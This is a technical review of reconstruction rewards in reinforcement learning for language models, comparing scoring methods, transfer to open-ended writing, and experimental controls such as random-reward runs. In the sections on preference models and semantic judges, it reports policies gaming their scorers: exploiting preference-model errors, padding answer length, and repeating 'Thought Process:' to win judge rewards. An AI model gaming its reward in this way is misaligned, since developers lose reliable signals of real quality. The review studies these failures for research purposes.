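# Whether reconstruction rewards teach skills that transfer to open-ended work

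## What a reconstruction reward is and what would count as transfer

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. It works best where a simple program can do the scoring, such as by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code against its tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that checking the model's final result is enough, so nobody has to show the model how to reach it.

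Most valuable writing and judgment has no correct answer to check against. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, point out that "correctness" is ill-defined for a story. A research plan can be tested by carrying it out, but that is slow and expensive, and Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, add that in medicine nobody can build a simulator accurate enough to replace the real trial. Even where a checker exists, it usually measures only a narrow kind of quality, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The usual substitute is a preference model, which learns to score outputs from human or AI comparisons. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that human comparisons are costly to collect and that a model in training can learn to exploit the preference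 model's mistakes.

A reconstruction reward is given to a model for recovering a hidden part of an existing document. A program hides the part and scores the model's attempt against the original text, which the model can't see. Almost any document can be used this way, so ordinary books, web pages and papers become training tasks without human labels. It is much harder to establish whether this practice also makes a model better at work with no hidden original, such as a new story, an essay or a piece of advice.

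### How the device works

The policy is the language model being trained. The withheld text, which researchers also call the reference, is the real passage, available to the scorer but not to the policy. A rollout is one sampled attempt by the policy at a task. In most of this work, a rollout begins with a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

The simplest reconstruction tasks have answers that can be checked exactly. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), a program removes several paragraphs from a long document, shuffles them and labels them with letters. The policy reads the remaining text and outputs an order, such as B, A, D, C. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) builds multiple-choice questions from internet text that previously had no checkable answer. Each question hides an important part of an explanation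 and offers the policy several plausible ways to fill the gap. More ambitious tasks are harder to score because the policy has to write something in its own words.

Reconstruction rewards all depend on grading being easier than writing. Goel and colleagues call the hidden material "privileged information" and the advantage it gives the grader a "generator-verifier gap". Their grader is a frozen copy of the model they train. It is no more capable than the policy, but it is given a checklist drawn from the real paper, and checking a plan against a list takes less skill than coming up with the plan. The method therefore doesn't need a stronger model as teacher.

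### One training step

A training algorithm turns the scores into adjustments to the model. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several rollouts on the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Dong and colleagues use this sentence as an illustration: electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared. A policy could be shown the sentence up to "charge" and asked for the next word. If it made four attempts, reasoning before each guess, a program would give each guess a reward of 1 if it matched the real word and 0 otherwise.

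| Rollout | Guess | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | and | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | magnitude | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | size | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the advantage in the last column. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the update makes all of rollouts 1 and 4 more likely, including their reasoning, and all of rollouts 2 and 3 less likely.

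If only rollout 1 had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the step. That is one reason to sample more attempts per prompt. Dong and colleagues sampled 8, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

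But in rollout 3, "charge magnitude" is good physics and good English, and it gets the same penalty as "charge and". A rollout with muddled reasoning and a lucky guess would get the full reward. Penalizing good answers is rarely a problem in mathematics, where a number that differs from the withheld one is wrong. In a novel, though, there might be a thousand good next sentences, and the author wrote one of them. A more lenient scorer can help, such as a semantic judge, which is a language model that decides whether an attempt means the same as the withheld text. But it still rejects a good sentence that means something else.

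### Three things a policy can recover

Ordinary pretraining also uses real continuations. At every position in an enormous corpus, the model reads the preceding text, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller, chosen set of texts. Both methods make the human author's words more probable, without the model sampling anything or writing any reasoning before it predicts.

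Reconstruction rewards depart from this by different amounts, depending on what the policy has to recover.

Some reconstruction rewards have the policy predict the text itself. Dong and colleagues have it reason and then predict the next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has it reason and then predict a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle, and uses a semantic judge to score the prediction. The corpus is the same kind of text that pretraining uses, but the update reinforces the policy's own reasoning and guess, and the original text is used only to check the guess.

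During training, Gurung and Lapata's policy writes a detailed plan for the next chapter of a novel, not the withheld chapter itself. Its input is a sketch of the novel, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. A frozen copy of the original model is then used to measure the real chapter's per-token perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, both with and without the plan. The more the plan lowers perplexity, the higher the reward. A useful plan can therefore look nothing like the chapter, which gives the policy more freedom than if it had to write the next sentence.

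Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a single token in *RLP*. Their reward is how much higher the real token's log-probability is when the model writes a thought first than when a slightly older average of the same model predicts without one. They omit the standard next-token loss and update the model only through the thought's tokens, so this is the cleanest contrast with pretraining.

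Other designs combine reinforcement of reasoning with SFT. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy with the log-probability it assigns to the reference answer after its chain of thought. Because the same model both reasons and predicts, the update reinforces helpful reasoning and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer, which is effectively SFT. A gain from such training might come entirely from the SFT component, so it is little evidence of better reasoning until somebody compares it with plain SFT on the same documents.

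A reconstruction reward can target a decision or idea that the text records. Goel and colleagues use a language model to extract a research goal from a published paper, along with a checklist of features that a sound plan should have. The policy sees only the goal. In one example, the goal is a system that automatically rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. The checklist includes a requirement that the goal doesn't mention, which is that the method should decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. A policy that thinks of a stopping rule by itself gets credit, whatever words it uses. Pretraining on the same paper would instead have trained the model on every sentence, including the acknowledgements. Because a model selects what goes into the checklist, the target is that model's interpretation of what mattered in the researchers'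 work, not exactly what they did.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area report success of several kinds, and readers (sometimes the researchers too) slide from one to another.

The most modest kind of transfer is better prediction of similar text. After training on competition mathematics, Dong and colleagues' model correctly predicted the next token at 23.75% of the hardest positions in held-out solutions from the same collection, compared with 20.43% for the starting model when it predicted directly. The reward trains this skill directly, so a lack of improvement would be worrying.

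Better scores on closed questions are more interesting. Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict sentences, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 31.3% to 39.4%. The skill carried over to a task somewhat different from the one used in training. Still, each question has one right answer, so we can't tell from this result whether the model has better taste or makes better choices when several answers would do.

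Another kind of result is better writing on the trained task. In Gurung and Lapata's pairwise comparisons, readers preferred chapters from the trained planner on almost every criterion. This is evidence that a reward for predictability can improve prose, and the test books were not in the training set. But the model was doing the task it was trained on, with the same kinds of notes as input. Goel and colleagues' main result, that machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals, is also an improvement on the trained task.

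The remaining outcome, better work on new open-ended tasks, is the only one that is transfer in the full sense. The task must differ from the training task and have no withheld text to match. For example, a model that learned from novels would have to write a better essay or give better advice. The gains that Goel and colleagues report across scientific fields only partly meet this standard, because the task is still to write a research plan and, in the automated tests, to satisfy a checklist from a hidden paper. *OPERA* (2026), which uses a perplexity-based reward, evaluates on four sets of writing tasks, including a creative-writing benchmark. Tests like these can measure transfer, provided that the training data doesn't resemble them too closely and the language models used as judges apply sensible standards.

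Models that score about the same on one kind of task can score very differently on another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Where and What to Reward?*, although none of their rewards is a reconstruction reward. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One copy was trained on mathematics with an answer checker, and another on open-ended conversation with a preference model and no reference answers. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the mathematics-trained copy scored 79.8% and the conversation-trained copy 79.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the mathematics-trained copy won 29.9% of comparisons and the conversation-trained copy won 61.2%.

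More checkable data did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts with an answer checker reached only 30.3%. The gap also remained on a second benchmark after a correction for answer length and formatting, so those don't account for it. The preference model and the judge model may still favor the same kinds of answers, which would inflate the second copy's score. The mathematics copy did improve on the untrained model's 4.3%, so practice on closed questions helped somewhat with conversation, though part of that rise may just be a raw pretrained model learning to answer in a usable form. For reconstruction, this shows only that two models with the same exam results can differ greatly on open-ended work, so exam results can't be used to measure it.

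### General skill or sharper imitation

Two hypotheses could explain why reconstruction training raises any of these scores.

According to the general-skill hypothesis, a model predicts what a competent writer did next by working out why the writer did it. Understanding a proof helps the model guess the next step, and keeping track of what each character knows and wants helps it plan the chapter in which a father reports his son missing. This kind of reasoning would also be useful for tasks very different from the original documents. Dong and colleagues claim that their training promotes deeper understanding over memorization, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning can uncover the thought process behind a text.

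The sharper-imitation hypothesis says that the policy mostly learns what documents of this sort tend to contain. Thrillers end chapters on a threat, and machine-learning papers run ablations. A policy that has absorbed enough of these regularities will score well without better judgment about when a threat or an ablation is a good idea. (The imitation ceiling, the claim that a model rewarded for matching human text cannot learn to do better than that text, is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.)

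If reconstruction rewards teach a general skill, gains should appear on unfamiliar open-ended tasks and exceed those from SFT on the same documents. If they teach imitation, gains should shrink as tasks move away from the training corpus, SFT should do about as well, and outputs should become more like the typical document, perhaps more polished but less varied. Testing on longer outputs could also help distinguish the two. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains a story writer with a rubric judge (a language model that scores against written criteria), argues that a model with only surface patterns will do worse as stories grow longer, because a long story needs an arc that holds together over thousands of tokens.

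The chain of thought should also differ. If the policy has learned a general reasoning skill, one would expect it to keep reasoning and to do worse without it. On long answers with no checker, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that under the log-probability reward the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and the results were about the same as SFT. This is consistent with imitation, at least for that reward and those tasks.

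Both hypotheses can be partly true of the same model. A planner can learn a general skill, such as tracking who knows what, and also a convention, such as ending on a threat. The reward would reinforce both, because either would make the real chapter easier to predict.

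## Five ways to score a free-form reconstruction

A policy that reconstructs a passage in its own words will almost never reproduce the original exactly, so the scoring method has to define how much credit an inexact reconstruction gets. Researchers have used exact match, word overlap, embedding similarity, the likelihood of the withheld text, and semantic judges. Different methods can rank the same attempts in opposite orders.

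Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She burned the letter before reading it." A program withholds it, and the policy makes three attempts at the next sentence:

- A: "She set fire to the letter unopened."
- B: "She read the letter before burning it."
- C: "She hid the letter in the piano."

Attempt A is a paraphrase. Attempt B reverses the order of events, so she now knows what the letter said. Attempt C describes a different event, though it might make better fiction.

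### Exact match

The exact-match reward is 1 if the attempt is equivalent to the withheld text and 0 otherwise. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that "equivalent" can allow for formatting and similar differences, so a program might ignore capitalization and punctuation. The check takes almost no compute. All three attempts get 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Exact match rarely rewards a wrong answer. It more often rejects a right one, even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. At least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

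*TinyV* (2025) traces most of these false rejections to natural language in the response or the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds that they are a particular problem once the policy is stronger. In fiction the whole answer is natural language, so exact match rejects nearly every good attempt. It therefore suits little beyond targets like a single next token or the order of shuffled paragraphs.

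### Word overlap

Overlap metrics give partial credit for shared words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Precision is the share of the attempt's n-grams that also occur in the withheld text, and recall is the share of the withheld text's n-grams that occur in the attempt. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The withheld sentence and all three attempts have seven words each, so for single words precision, recall and F1 are the same number.

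| Attempt | Shared words | Single-word F1 | Shared two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | she, the, letter | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1 of 6 |
| B (reversed order) | she, the, letter, before, it | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2 of 6 |
| C (different event) | she, the, letter | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1 of 6 |

The reversed meaning scores highest, and the paraphrase scores the same as the text about the piano. GRPO would assign advantages of about −0.71 to A, +1.41 to B and −0.71 to C, so the update would train the policy to reverse the plot.

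BLEU and ROUGE are more elaborate versions of the same count. BLEU comes from machine translation and is based on precision. It usually takes the geometric mean of the scores for runs of one to four words and penalizes very short attempts. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, and none of the three attempts shares a four-word run with the original, so plain BLEU scores them all 0, though smoothed versions exist for single sentences. ROUGE comes from summarization and is based on recall. Its variant ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the letter sentences, that series has three, five and three words, which gives the same ranking as in the table.

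Looser word matching can make things worse. The metric METEOR also counts words with the same stem, so "burning" matches "burned" and "read" matches "reading". Attempt B then matches all seven words.

The same problem occurs with ordinary sentences. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and both BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Still, overlap needs no neural network and takes almost no compute, and some training methods, such as BLEUBERI and RLVRR, build rewards on it.

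### Embedding similarity

BERTScore, the metric that Zhang and colleagues proposed, replaces identical words with similar ones. A pretrained encoder, which is a language model that reads text but doesn't write it, turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vector depends on the whole sentence, so "burned" gets a different one in a sentence about letters than in a sentence about calories. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

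- recall = the average, over tokens in the withheld text, of the highest similarity to any token in the attempt
- precision = the average, over tokens in the attempt, of the highest similarity to any token in the withheld text
- BERTScore = the F1 of the two

An optional weighting makes rare words count more, so "burned" would matter more than "the". If the task needs a yes-or-no verdict, a program can accept everything that scores above a threshold, as *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) does. Scoring requires running a fairly small encoder once over each text.

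The exact scores for the letter attempts depend on the encoder, but the paraphrase should score higher because "fire" can now match "burned". The reversed sentence could still score high, because each of its words has a close relative in the original and the formula matches each word independently. Only the encoder's sensitivity to context can lower its score. Zhang and colleagues argue that contextual embeddings capture word order, and they found BERTScore more robust than other metrics on a set of adversarial paraphrases. That makes it better than counting words, but similar embeddings don't guarantee the same meaning.

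A further step is to train the encoder to predict quality ratings. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, did this with PrefBERT, an encoder of 150 million parameters. They assembled 19,000 training examples, each with a reference answer, a generated answer and a quality rating s from 1 to 5. They rescaled each rating to (s − 1)/4, so that it ran from 0 to 1. PrefBERT reads the two answers together as one string, compresses them into a vector h, and outputs

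reward = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the rescaled rating. PrefBERT never sees the prompt, so it knows what the user asked for only through the reference.

### Training with overlap, embeddings and PrefBERT

Li, Chang and colleagues compared four scorers by using each as a reward: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and a 3-billion-parameter preference model that doesn't use the reference. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts. The prompts came from collections of Reddit explanations, general instructions, and prompts that a language model had written to fit existing documents. Answers averaged 185 words. The researchers also trained another copy with SFT on the reference answers.

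GPT-4 rated answers to about 3,350 test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the study's authors rated answers to 150 prompts on the same scale, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| 3B model | GPT-4 mean | Human mean | Human ratings of 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
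| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| Preference-model reward | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| SFT on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the larger model slightly lower after training with the overlap and embedding rewards, and clearly higher after training with PrefBERT. The gaps were wider for the smaller model, whose mean rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore, but rose to 3.74 with PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated responses just as highly when the preference model supplied the reward, but that reward had mostly taught the policy to write at length, and human raters disliked the results.

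The human evidence for PrefBERT is weaker than it first looks. Its overall mean rating is only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's. When the raters ranked all seven models, PrefBERT's estimated win rate was 17.4% and ROUGE-L's was 17.1%, where seven equally good models would each have had about 14.3%. At least one figure must also be wrong, because PrefBERT's overall human mean of 3.36 is lower than its mean on each of the three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If the collection means are right, PrefBERT's advantage over ROUGE-L is larger than 0.05.

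During training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25, and the study suggests that such signals may be too weak to learn from. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences can count as much as large ones. The more likely problem is that these differences don't track quality.

PrefBERT also has biases that training passes on to the model. The share of answers with markdown formatting rose from 29% to 81%. In one example that the study presents as better instruction-following, the prompt asks who a certain man is. The reference answer and the untrained model both describe a film actor, but the PrefBERT-trained model describes the founder of an online furniture company. A scorer that enforced agreement with the reference should have discouraged that answer.

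It is also unclear how much the reference contributes. PrefBERT learned from quality ratings, so it may reward fluent, well-organized answers regardless of how closely they match the reference. The study doesn't test a version without the reference, which would have separated the two effects. SFT on the same references produced the worst model. The study attributes this partly to the Reddit answers used as references, which are casual and sometimes wrong. A scorer that rewarded only resemblance to those answers would have the same problem.

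### Likelihood of the withheld text

A likelihood reward is high when the policy's reasoning makes the real withheld sentence easy to predict. The policy writes its chain of thought, then a program appends the real sentence and the model processes it in a single pass. That pass yields the probability the model gave to each real token, given the prompt, the reasoning and the tokens before it. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, the reward depends on the reasoning and the reference but not on any sampled answer, so training doesn't need to sample one.

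In the letter example, there would therefore be no attempts A, B and C, and the reward would compare chains of thought instead. In one, the model might conclude that the woman dreads what the letter says and would rather never know, which makes "burned" and "before reading" more likely. In another, it might conclude that she needs to keep the letter safe from her husband, which makes "hid" more likely and "burned" less likely.

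There are several ways to combine the token probabilities. Suppose the model, without any reasoning, gives the seven words of the withheld sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. After reasoning about dread, "burned" rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and "before" from 0.05 to 0.2, and the rest stay the same. (These numbers are invented.)

| Reward | How to compute it | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
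|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | multiply the probabilities | 0.00008 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Log-probability | add their logarithms | −9.42 | −5.73 | 3.69 |
| Log-probability per token | divide that sum by 7 | −1.35 | −0.82 | 0.53 |
| Mean token probability | average the probabilities | 0.523 | 0.557 | 0.034 |

A method called VeriFree uses the plain probability, which is the chance that the policy would write exactly the withheld text. On average, this gives the same reward as sampling attempts and checking them for an exact match, with less random variation. But like exact match, it undervalues paraphrases. If the reasoning makes the policy certain that she destroys the letter, but the policy prefers "set fire to" over the original "burned", the real sentence gets a lower probability. Gupta and Joshi report that probability-based rewards in general give correct paraphrases too little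 credit.

Plain probability also becomes tiny on long texts. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, which is quite good for prose, a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning raises every token to 0.55, the passage becomes almost 14,000 times more likely, but its probability is still only about 10⁻²⁶. Both rewards are effectively zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't reliably help, because implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and that constant is far larger than the rewards. The log-probability rises from −69.3 to −59.8, which is a usable difference.

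Experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues support this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on long mathematical proofs. Its perplexity on the reference proofs stayed at its starting value of 3.62 with the probability reward, but fell to 3.04 with the log-probability reward. VeriFree avoids the problem by dropping training questions whose answers are longer than seven tokens. The letter sentence, with its full stop, would probably exceed that limit.

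Dividing the log-probability by length stops long documents from dominating training. It can't change which of several chains of thought scores highest on the same prompt, since all of them are scored on the same withheld text. Another variant, JEPO, averages the probabilities across a group of chains of thought before taking the logarithm. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and the simple log-probability on questions with checkable answers when the model answered with its most likely tokens.

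*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean token probability instead of the product, because a single unlikely word can greatly change the product. In the paper's example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 give a product one-fifth as large as 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 do, though the difference might only be a synonym. The two means are 0.54 and 0.55. Replacing the mean with the product lowered the model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

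For fiction, though, this robustness has a price. In the invented example, the reasoning made "burned" ten times more likely, and the mean moved by only 0.034. The surprising word is often the one that carries the story. A log-probability gives it a great deal of weight and a mean gives it very little. (The variants also favor different behavior at their optimum, since log-probability punishes confident mistakes far more.)

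Many likelihood rewards measure the gain over a no-reasoning baseline. Some sentences are easier to predict than others regardless of the reasoning, and subtracting the baseline isolates what the reasoning added. Yu and colleagues subtract the score without reasoning and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Leaving this step out lowered their TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. Subtracting the same number from every rollout on a prompt has no effect by itself under GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average, but clipping gives the same zero to every chain of thought that made the real answer less likely. Gurung and Lapata's chapter-planning reward also measures the gain over a baseline, using perplexity.

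To test the reward, Yu and colleagues had people label sampled responses to 50 general-knowledge prompts and 50 mathematical ones, then measured how often a scorer ranks a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the general prompts, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a specially trained verifier model scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put the mean-probability reward at about 0.90, which is high for a reward that needs no separate scoring model. But the prompts had correct answers, so the test can't show whether the reward would give a high score to a good scene that differs from the author's.

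### Semantic judges

A semantic judge usually reads the prompt, the withheld text and the attempt. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as r(x, a, y), where x is the prompt, a the reference answer and y the response. The judge can output a verdict of 0 or 1, or a soft score in between. The paper reports that strong language models with a reference to compare against agree closely with human graders.

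In the letter example, a competent judge corrects the scores of the first two attempts. It accepts the paraphrase (A) and rejects the reversed order (B), giving A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.41 for A and −0.71 each for B and C. This reverses the ranking of A and B under word overlap.

The designer still has to decide how closely a reconstruction must match the original. An attempt that calls the letter "unopened" implies that she hadn't read it, but a strict judge might require the attempt to mention reading. The sentence-prediction work of Li, Li and colleagues has both a strict reward and a looser one that accepts a matching prefix.

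Judges use more compute than the other scorers because a language model has to process every attempt. The added compute can be modest if the judge scores only the doubtful cases. Gupta and Joshi cite one system that calls a 1.5-billion-parameter model only after a rule has rejected an answer, which adds 6% to the time per training step. In another system that combines rules with a judge, training took 25.7% longer.

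The more serious problem is that judges tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model judge on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but a mistake that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin training. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge rewarded them. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found that model-based verifiers were easier to exploit in training than rules, even though they were more accurate in static tests. It recommends verifiers that output a score directly over those that write out a judgment.

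Even a perfect judge gives no reward to attempt C. Somebody in the house may still find the letter in the piano, so the next ten chapters might be better for it, but the policy gets the same penalty as for the botched sentence in which she reads the letter first. A likelihood reward is somewhat more lenient, because reasoning about why she dreads the letter could earn credit even if it would have led the policy to hide the letter. Reasoning that settles on the piano would probably still score poorly.

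Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors by the verifier from errors in what it is asked to verify, and a better judge fixes only the first kind. Rejecting the piano is an error of the second kind, because the judge is asked whether the two sentences mean the same thing, and they don't. Some of these penalties may cancel out over a large corpus, since another novelist may have hidden a letter in similar circumstances. A very unusual idea would be penalized almost every time, because hardly any author has written it.

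## How to test whether open-ended work improved

A policy might learn to write better even if its scorer penalizes unusual ideas, or learn only to imitate even if the scorer accepts good paraphrases. Testing for improvement therefore requires giving the trained policy new work and comparing the results with those of carefully chosen alternatives.

### The ideal experiment

Researchers could test a policy trained to reconstruct passages from novels by asking it for an op-ed about a housing proposal, advice for someone whose business partner has stopped answering messages, and a plan for a small medical study. None of these tasks has a withheld text, so the policy can't do well by recovering one. They also differ from novels in genre, so habits learned from fiction won't help much. Adding tasks closer to the training data, such as short stories and memoirs, would help test whether gains shrink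 with distance from the corpus, as the sharper-imitation hypothesis predicts.

Readers would see two outputs for the same prompt, in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers would fix the prompts, sampling settings and length limits before looking at any results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts with a good reading procedure. Eleven professional writing evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply a common rubric, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. Paired texts had similar lengths and no grammatical or factual errors. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least a point. This filter makes sense for testing judges, but a transfer experiment has to keep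 the close pairs too, because discarding them would make a small improvement look large.

A model judge can cover many more pairs than readers can. It should come from a different family than the training scorer, because the policy may learn to produce whatever its scorer rewards, and a related judge would probably reward the same things. A judge from the policy's own family is also risky, because it may score related models higher or lower than expected. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* calls that deviation "family bias" and estimates it for several judges, though from small samples. Switching families solves only part of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges make such similar errors that together they amount to about two independent votes.

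### What the control runs rule out

A trained policy can beat its starting model for reasons that have nothing to do with reconstruction. Each control run removes one of them.

| Control run | If it does as well as the reconstruction policy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, with a good prompt and room to reason | Reasoning or prompting explains the gain |
| SFT on the same documents | Exposure to the texts is enough |
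| Equal compute with a random reward | The updates bring out something the model could already do |
| Equal compute with a format-only reward | The policy learned to present its answers properly |
| Equal compute with a quality judge as the reward | Reconstruction has no advantage over rewarding quality directly |

A bad prompt can make the untrained model look much worse than it is. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the competition problems of MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template.

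SFT is also a strong baseline. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 writing samples, and its score on their benchmark rose from 7.43 to 8.46 out of 10. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 8.55. If a reconstruction policy improved by the same amount, an SFT control would be needed to tell whether the reconstruction reward added anything beyond SFT. SFT uses much less compute per document than sampling rollouts does, so a fair comparison should allow it several passes through the data.

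A format-only reward could matter in writing as well as mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's gain outside the training domain comes from answer format. In an essay, the equivalent format changes might be finishing the piece, leaving out a chatty introduction, or adding headings that raise a judge's score.

The quality-judge run mainly addresses a practical question. Even if reconstruction teaches a general skill, a developer would want to know whether it works better than rewarding good essays directly. Human readers have to make that comparison, because any judge similar to the one used in training would give the quality-judge policy an unfair advantage.

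### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that the random-reward control matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
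| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer that matched a wrong label | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

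Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, the untrained model wrote Python as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. They also forced the untrained model to begin its answers with a sentence about using Python, and that alone raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

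Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to do because of how GRPO clips updates. Random rewards give every behavior an expected advantage of zero, but clipping limits how far a token's probability can move from its old value, and this affects rare and common tokens differently. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gain no longer appeared reliably, and performance rose or fell by chance across random seeds. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, which is how spread out the model's choices are.

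Wu, Zhang and colleagues blame memorized test problems instead. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

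Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved OLMo-2, a model from another family, on synthetic arithmetic. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after a stage with more curated data had begun. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the rollouts came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal abilities that a model has but rarely uses.

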